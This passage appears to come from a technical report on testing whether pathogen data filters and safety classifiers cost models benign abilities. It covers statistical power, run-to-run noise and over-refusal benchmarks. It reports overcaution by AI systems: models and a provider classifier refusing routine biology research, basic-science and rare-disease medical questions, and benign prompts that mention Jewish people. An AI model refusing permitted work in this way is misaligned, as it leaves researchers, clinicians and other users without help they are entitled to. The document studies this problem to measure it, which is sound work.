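That may be the right decision for a pathogen filter, but it is a decision about what the model may lose. A designer who wrote down only the harm still makes that decision when choosing the test questions. It's better to make it before seeing any results, which removes the temptation to drop a subject the model did badly on.

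### How many questions it takes

MMLU has 310 high-school and 144 college biology questions in its test set, 454 in all. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 60% accuracy on 454 questions, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. For two models tested on separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, so a two-point drop would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

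Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions needed. For a drop from p₁ to p₂ between independent samples, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a fall from 60% to 58%, n is about 9,500 questions per model.

Scoring both models on the same questions reduces this number a good deal. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count, and the formula becomes

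n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right.

Suppose that, of the 454 questions, the unfiltered model gets 40 right that the filtered model gets wrong, and the filtered model gets 24 right that the unfiltered model gets wrong. The filtered model's score is then lower by 16 questions, or 3.5 percentage points. If the filter made no difference, each of the 64 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least this bad for the filtered model would occur about 3% of the time. Treating the two scores as independent would put that chance at about 14%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend the paired test, a version of the one Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

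The saving depends on how similar the models are. Kübler and colleagues give about 10% as a typical d for a model and its compressed version, and Singh found a median of 14% on MMLU. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared ordinary pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here. An unlearned model could resemble either case, but a model trained from scratch on filtered data is probably closer to Wang's.

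| Comparison | Questions needed to detect a 2-point drop | Smallest drop that 454 questions can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples of questions | 9,500 | 9.1 points |
| Same questions, d = 24% | 4,700 | 6.4 points |
| Same questions, d = 14% | 2,700 | 4.9 points |
| Same questions, d = 10% | 2,000 | 4.2 points |

Even in the best case, MMLU has too few biology questions to detect a two-point loss reliably. A developer can write more questions, or get a more precise result from each one by averaging several answers or scoring the probability of the correct option. Adding near-copies of existing questions helps much less. When questions came in groups about the same passage, Miller found that the true standard error could be three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

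### What "no observed degradation" can mean

O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". They tested those capabilities with thousands of questions, so a large loss is unlikely. The same result for biology would be much weaker evidence because that test has only 454 questions. Even if two separately trained models got exactly the same score on it, the 95% margin would be about 4.5 points either way. On Anthropic's relative score, which subtracts the points expected from guessing, a loss of that size would be 13% of the model's measurable biology ability.

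To claim that nothing important was lost, a developer has to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and then rule out a larger one. Developers rarely do this. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with such a limit set beforehand.

Singh calculates that 2,164 MMLU questions are enough to rule out a two-point change in a typical compressed model. But the formula gives an 80% chance of success only for ruling out a drop, which is what matters for a filter. Ruling out a change in either direction takes about 3,000 questions. For separately trained models, ruling out a two-point drop takes about 3,700.

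A filtered model can also lose some abilities and gain others without its score changing. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 pairs of models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those pairs the two models got different questions right. Reading the questions that the filtered model no longer answers correctly takes little effort, and it would show whether most of them were about, say, vaccines.

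Adding test questions can't remove the variation between training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that benchmark scores varied widely among 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test.

If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, a comparison of one filtered and one unfiltered model has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, however long the test is. With five runs of each, this minimum falls to 0.6 points. *ReScraper* (2026) saved compute by repeating training only for its smallest models, which had 400 million parameters, with five runs on each of two training sets. The same approach would suit tests of a data filter, though small models may know too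 little advanced biology to show a loss of that knowledge.

It also helps to check the test on cases where the answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and includes changes whose effect is already known. For a pathogen filter, the known change could be a crude filter that drops every biology textbook. If the test of adjacent capabilities can't detect that change, its result for the real filter is very weak evidence.

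### Test sets for over-refusal

XSTest (2024) has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, along with unsafe prompts of similar form. A typical safe prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts, which language models wrote and screened. Models' scores still differ on both benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) kept both in its analysis but dropped the over-refusal part of WildGuard, another safety benchmark, because models already scored close to the best possible result on it.

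Newer tests go deeper into one field or cover other kinds of system:

- *BioTIER* has 144 benign biology prompts by specialists with doctorates. Ten of its 24 benign themes are close to the boundary, such as biosafety and virology.
- Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, adapted 61 routine research tasks from published papers, most with data files attached, and added 46 tasks that conceal a hazard.
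- *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents go ahead with actions they should take and hold back from those they shouldn't.
- *AOR-Bench* (2026) uses harmless audio that sounds harmful.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran 21 mostly older open-weight models on OR-Bench in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. The table gives their results and those of the newer tests, whose models date from mid-2026 or earlier.

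| Test | Systems | Benign items refused |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 21 open-weight models | 0.26% to 40.7% |
| *BioTIER* | Most of 52 models | Under 2% |
| *BioTIER* | Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest | 23.7% |
| *BioSecBench-Refusal* | 16 combinations of model and agent software | 7% to 74% |
| *SteerBench-Work* | Average over 30 model settings | 28.1% |
| *AOR-Bench* | Qwen3-Omni | 48.8% |

A model that answers everything gets a perfect score on benign prompts, so these tests also need dangerous ones. Weidener and Brkić added 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse, and three of their 19 models refused only 1 of 75 attempts. For the main comparison, they wrote 47 sets of three prompts, each set applying the same protein-design task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and one from a tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin. They subtracted the refusal rate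 for the harmless proteins from the rate for the most dangerous group. By this measure, Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the groups apart, although it ranked only seventh in total refusals.

### Disputed labels

Experts disagree about which requests a model should answer. One of Weidener and Brkić's most dangerous prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and their measure rewards a refusal. Wintermute and colleagues class a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin as routine, because it resembles research on antivenom. They add that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that the tasks measure how strict a developer has chosen to be. *BioTIER*, by contrast, holds that a model should never refuse any of the paper's benign prompts.

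A refusal rate of 74% on routine research therefore reflects both error and policy. A developer can separate the two by having several specialists label each item independently and reporting disputed items separately. It also helps to add a third label for items that a filter should flag but not refuse. *BioFirewall* has a group of 120 such genes.

### Blind spots shared with the training data

Benign test items often come from the same source as the filter's benign training examples. If one person writes both sets, a subject that person forgot will be missing from both, and the test won't detect whether the filter wrongly removes material on it. The same can happen when one language model generates both sets, or when both come from a collection labelled "general biology" that leaves out virology.

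Holding out whole topics is a better test of whether a filter blocks too much than holding out a random tenth of the examples, which would cover the same topics as the rest. A developer with 40 benign topics could set aside ten, chosen at random, before anyone generates training data. If the finished filter blocks 2% of requests on the 30 known topics and 20% on the ten hidden ones, it has learned to allow the listed topics without learning the general boundary between benign and harmful requests. It will probably do as badly on other topics that nobody thought to list.

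The hidden topics still come from the original list, so some test items should come from outsiders, such as working virologists or teachers, who haven't seen it. A developer should also hold out formats and languages, and reserve one test set for a single use at the end, because a test becomes part of the filter's design once the team adjusts a threshold after seeing the results. Public tests become less reliable for the same reason, since anyone can train on them. Wintermute and colleagues have published only two of their 107 tasks, mainly for biosecurity reasons, which also keeps the rest out of training data.

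### Telling the causes apart

| What the tests show | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fall even far from the harm, or answers turn into nonsense | Unlearning is too strong or its retain term too weak | Read open-ended answers, then repeat with a weaker forget term |
| Wrong answers increase only next to the harm | The filter removed adjacent material | Add adjacent examples and retrain; if the loss remains, the subjects may be inseparable |
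| The system refuses some wordings and answers others | A classifier or refusal training reacts to words | Replace the alarming word, and also put it in a harmless sentence |
| School questions pass and advanced ones don't | The benign list stops too early, or the classifier can't follow the subject | Extend the list first, then try a larger classifier |
| Losses appear in one dialect or language | The filter had too few benign examples in it | Send the same requests in both versions |
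| Small losses move around between runs | Noise | Train again with a different random seed |

Reading the model's answers matters for the first row because a multiple-choice score can fail to reveal a collapse in the model's abilities. Singh and colleagues report, for example, that gradient ascent leaves a model unusable on open-ended tasks.

Refusals can also cluster in subjects close to the harmful one, where they look like missing knowledge unless evaluators count them separately. The shares that Okonkwo and colleagues report imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the basic-science questions in the medical exam but only 3% of the clinical ones. They ran these tests in July, before Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. On a test of diagnosing rare diseases, the model refused 99.4% of cases, and removing the instruction to act as a clinical support system restored answers to only 9.3%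 of them. The framing of the request was therefore not the main trigger. The lists of symptoms stayed the same, so the classifier could have been reacting to particular terms in them or to the subject as a whole.

Wintermute and colleagues attribute most refusals in their tests to surface wording, partly because systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hidden hazards (a correlation of 0.91). That correlation would also appear if some companies were stricter about all biology. Their better evidence is that GPT-5.5's provider blocked 40% of routine tasks before the model could work on them, while the model itself declined only 4%.

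Words that name a group of people can also trigger refusals. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Blocking people because of how they write is a different fault and needs a different test. To check whether a group's name triggers refusals, the developer changes the group named in the prompt and keeps the dialect the same. To check whether dialect does, the developer rewrites the prompt in another dialect and has fluent speakers confirm that both versions ask the same thing.
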